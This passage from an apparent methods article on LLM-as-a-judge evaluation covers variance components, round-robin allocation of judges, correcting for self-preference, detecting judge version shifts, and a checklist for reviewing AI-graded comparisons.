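| 5 | 3 | 8 | 16,920 | A further 5% lower |

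Using three prompts and three judges takes 9 times as many calls as the simplest design and roughly halves the standard error. The full grid takes 120 times as many calls as the simplest design but lowers the standard error very little further, because it has the same three judges and most of its extra calls are repeats. Repeats reduce a source of variance that already contributed less than 0.5% of the variance of the safe rate, while terms involving the judge contributed 73%. A team limited to 141 calls could still lower the standard error by 9% by using fewer items and more judges.

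These are projections, but Messing also tested the method on MMLU, where true accuracy can be computed from the answer key. Using the budget for three repeats of every call produced 1.6 to 2.4 times as much error as following the decision study, which allocated calls to new questions first and then to new prompts. MMLU is scored without a judge, so the test supports the method but doesn't show how many judges to use.

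The same components give a better confidence interval than the ordinary one, which accounts only for variation between items. Messing computed ordinary intervals on Chatbot Arena matches, using one judge and one prompt at a time, and checked how often they contained the average over three judges and five prompts. Coverage was reasonable with 100 matches, but with 2,000 the nominal 95% intervals contained that average only 78% of the time. Intervals that included the judge and prompt components stayed at or above 95%.

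In Messing's safety and ideology data, the ordinary standard errors were 53% to 70% too small, so the intervals should have been two to three times as wide. Some benchmarks publish even narrower intervals that reflect only the variation between reruns on the same items. The corrected intervals allow for a change of judges, so they are too wide for a team that will always use the same panel.

Averaging over judges and prompts also makes a leaderboard harder to game. Suppose a developer submits 27 equally good versions of a model and publishes only the best score. On Messing's Arena data, luck would add about 56 points to the model's Elo rating (the scale Arena uses for ranking) with one judge and one prompt, and 32 points with three judges and five prompts.

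### Round-robin judging

A team with a fixed budget must decide how to divide its grading calls between judges and answers. Zhu and colleagues compare three allocations that use every judge in a panel of T. Suppose there are n questions and the team can make B calls per question for each evaluated model.

- **All judges:** every judge scores every answer. The team can grade only B/T answers per question, but the judges' offsets from the panel average cancel.
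- **Random judge:** the model writes B answers per question, and a randomly chosen judge scores each one. There are more answers, but chance may give the lenient judges more than their share.
- **Round-robin:** the model again writes B answers, and the judges take turns, so the offsets cancel here too.

For all judges, the answer variance is divided by n × B/T and the residual variance by n × B. The other two allocations divide every component by n × B, and only random judging includes the judge component:

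all judges = [T × V(answer) + V(residual)]/(n × B)

random judge = [V(answer) + V(judge) + V(residual)]/(n × B)

round-robin = [V(answer) + V(residual)]/(n × B)

These formulas leave out V(question)/n, which is the same for all three. The next table applies them to the earlier MT-Bench components for Qwen as the evaluated model. With 80 questions, five judges and five calls per question, n × B is 400:

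| Allocation | Calculation | Variance of Qwen's average |
|---|---|---|
| All judges | (5 × 0.266 + 1.486)/400 | 0.0070 |
| Random judge | (0.266 + 0.947 + 1.486)/400 | 0.0067 |
| Round-robin | (0.266 + 1.486)/400 | 0.0044 |

Round-robin judging has 35% less variance than random judging and 38% less than using all judges on each answer. Across the five evaluated models, Zhu and colleagues found that it cut variance by about 27% to 40% compared with random judging.

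Both comparisons treat the 80 questions as fixed. If they are a sample of the questions the team cares about, V(question)/n adds 1.530/80 = 0.019 to every row, and the advantage over random judging falls to 9%. Using several judges at all brings the larger gain, since the variance would be about 0.95 if one randomly chosen judge scored everything.

The earlier ranking test, which counted how often the top model differed from the full panel's choice, also covered the other two allocations and a larger budget:

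| Allocation | Wrong top model, 5 calls per question | Wrong top model, 50 calls per question |
|---|---|---|
| Single judge | 51% | About 50% |
| Random judge | 33% | 6.7% |
| All judges | 27% | 2.5% |
| Round-robin | 20% | 0.2% |

Making ten times as many calls did not improve the single judge's results, because extra calls don't change which model that judge prefers. On MindEval, a single judge ranked the wrong model first in 20% of resamples, and the other three allocations never did. The choice among those three therefore matters less when the models are easy to tell apart.

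The test measures success by agreement with the panel's own average, so it can't show that the panel is right. Round-robin judging doesn't remove any bias the judges share. It also doesn't remove self-preference, because each model still gets a fifth of its scores from itself. If GPT gives its own answers 0.79 points too much, as the earlier calculation suggested, its panel average is 0.16 points too high, which is five times the gap between GPT and Gemini.

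A judge's unusual reactions to particular questions or answers don't cancel either, although they average out over many calls. If one judge costs far more than the others, giving all the judges equal turns may not be the best use of the budget.

### Removing self-scores without changing the panel

If we correct for self-preference by deleting each judge's scores of its own answers and averaging the rest, every model has a different panel, so differences in the judges' severity no longer cancel. The last two columns below are calculated from the MT-Bench averages and do not appear in the paper by Zhu and colleagues.

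| Evaluated model | All five judges | Without self-scores, plain average | Without self-scores, adjusted for severity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 8.75 | 8.47 | 8.68 |
| GPT | 8.72 | 8.73 | 8.56 |
| Claude | 8.61 | 8.64 | 8.55 |
| Llama | 7.86 | 7.65 | 7.82 |
| Qwen | 7.13 | 6.91 | 6.79 |

Deleting each model's scores of itself and taking a plain average drops Gemini from first place to third. Gemini is the most lenient judge, and it is the only model that loses Gemini's scores. GPT is the strictest judge, so it gains from losing its own scores. The deletion, which was meant to remove favouritism, therefore rewards strict judges and penalizes lenient ones.

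The last column comes from fitting a simple additive equation to the 20 remaining cells:

average score = evaluated model + judge

The judge effects sum to zero, and Gemini's estimated effect as a judge is +0.84, which means it scores leniently. The four judges that score Gemini's answers therefore have effects that sum to −0.84, or −0.21 on average. Adding 0.21 to Gemini's plain average of 8.47 gives 8.68. GPT's estimated effect as a judge is −0.68, so the four judges that score GPT's answers are 0.17 points too lenient on average, and its 8.73 becomes 8.56.

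In lme4, the analyst can delete the self-scores and fit the usual formula to the remaining rows. With only five judges, making the judge a fixed effect is safer, because shrinkage would leave part of each judge's severity uncorrected. In this additive fit, keeping the self-scores and giving each judge its own fixed self-preference coefficient produces the same model estimates.

A simpler check is to compare any two models using only the judges outside that pair. Qwen, Llama and Claude all score Gemini higher than GPT, which supports the adjusted order. Gemini's lead over Claude is less secure, because Llama scores Claude higher than Gemini. GPT and Claude are effectively tied.

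The adjustment assumes that a judge is equally strict with every model, which is clearly false for Qwen, whose scores span a narrow range. It corrects for the unequal panels but doesn't remove the other judge × model interactions. The same problem arises if a team deletes all the scores a model received from judges in its own family. The grid must also still connect all the judges after the deletions. For its next grid, the team could avoid the problem by choosing judges from families that it isn't evaluating.

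### When the judge changes

The 133-point drop from Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6, mentioned earlier, was the largest of five version changes that Sunkavalli measured on the Portuguese essays:

| Older judge | Newer judge | Change in average score |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −133 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 | −19 |
| Nova Lite | Nova 2 Lite | +125 |
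| Llama 3.3 70B | Llama 4 Maverick | −71 |

All five changes were larger than chance would explain, and they went in both directions. Sonnet became more lenient in one update and much stricter in the next, so a team can't predict the direction from the last update.

To detect a change, a team can have both versions score a fixed set of answers and run a paired t-test on the differences. With 20 essays, Sunkavalli's variant of this method had at least an 86% chance of detecting each of the four larger shifts. Detecting the 19-point shift required about 100 essays. False alarms occurred 4% to 6% of the time.

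For an 80% chance of detecting a shift, a team needs roughly

answers = 8 × (standard deviation of the differences/shift)²

If the differences between versions have a standard deviation of 80 points, the monitor needs about 20 answers to detect a 50-point shift and about 130 to detect a 20-point shift.

Monitoring agreement with human scores is less efficient. For the 133-point shift, an agreement monitor with 20 essays had a 77% chance of raising an alarm, and it couldn't show the direction or size of the change. Teams should also run their monitor on a schedule to catch unannounced updates. If the provider offers dated versions of the model, using one reduces the risk of an unannounced update until the provider withdraws that version.

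A severity monitor can miss a worse failure. Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, tested three updates of open-weight judges on proposals for machine learning research. They expressed the shift in average score in standard deviations (SD):

| Update | Change in average | Change in the top 30% of proposals | Tied pairs of proposals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 to 3.6 | 0.33 SD more lenient | 37% | 18% |
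| Gemma 3 to 4 | 0.11 SD stricter, but the interval includes zero | 39% | 26% |
| Mistral Small 3.1 to 3.2 | 0.45 SD more lenient | 59% | 86% |

The new Mistral judge gave 93% of the proposals the same score. It still wrote a different, specific explanation for each one, so someone reading a few of its reviews might not notice a problem. A severity monitor would detect a lenient shift, but subtracting that shift would leave the scores just as useless for choosing between proposals.

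The failure also depended on the prompt and the task. Rewording the prompt restored some of the variation in scores, and the same judge could still tell good code reviews from bad ones. A team therefore has to test a new version on its own task with its own prompt.

Zhang and Yang propose an audit of about 200 calls that checks for three problems in order. If the new judge gives nearly everything the same score, the team should not use it for that task. If the ranking of the answers has changed more than it normally does between runs, the team should score the old answers again with the new judge. If only the average score has changed, recalibration is enough.

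They set the audit's thresholds after seeing some of the data, so its success on those three updates is weak evidence that it works. With the thresholds fixed, the audit gave the expected diagnosis for two later pairs of commercial models, which is encouraging but a small test. The Gemma result also shows why test answers should resemble real ones. On a set that included deliberately clean and flawed proposals, the new version looked 0.30 SD stricter, almost three times the shift on ordinary proposals.

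### Checking another team's analysis

Published papers often leave out what a reader needs to assess an AI-graded comparison. *Ask Which, Not How Good* audited papers with such comparisons and found that 91% named the judge, but only 39% gave its version. About 46% reported any uncertainty, and 20% said whether the team had repeated the evaluation.

The record of individual calls matters too. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026), an audit of eight judges, counts others' ability to see which grades the software failed to read, and what it recorded instead, as part of a judge's reliability. In *Ask Which, Not How Good*, the software connecting to the judges at first answered 99.8% of repeat calls with a stored copy of the earlier response, which made the judges look perfectly consistent.

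A reviewer can use these questions to check another team's analysis:

| Question | Why it matters |
|---|---|
| Is the claim about a ranking or an absolute score? | Severity cancels in a ranking if every model has the same judges. It doesn't cancel in an absolute score. |
| Which judges does the claim cover? | An interval for a fixed panel says nothing about other judges. |
| What were the judge versions, dates, settings and full prompts? | Without them, nobody can repeat the grading or detect an update. |
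| Which factors did the team cross, and which did it hold constant? | The data can't show the effect of a judge or template that never varied. |
| How many separate answers did each judge score for each model? | Repeated scores of one answer can't replace new answers. |
| Were the repeats new calls, and what happened to failed ones? | Stored responses hide random variation, and failures may affect some models more than others. |
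| Does the analysis give signed effects in score points, with intervals? | A variance has no direction, and its share depends on the scale. |
| Does the main result survive without each judge in turn? | One unusual judge can produce most of an interaction. |
| How did the team treat self-scores and scores within a family? | Keeping them can preserve favouritism. Deleting them without adjusting for severity can change the ranking. |
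| Which sources of variation does the error bar include? | Intervals based only on items or reruns are usually too narrow. |
| Who provided the outside scores, and do they cover a random sample of every model's answers? | Only outside scores can reveal an error that all the judges share. |
| Do the corrections come from the same judge version, prompt, domain and evaluated models? | A correction from other conditions can make the error larger. |
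| How many judges, prompts and model versions did the team try before choosing what to publish? | Publishing only the best of many results inflates the score. |
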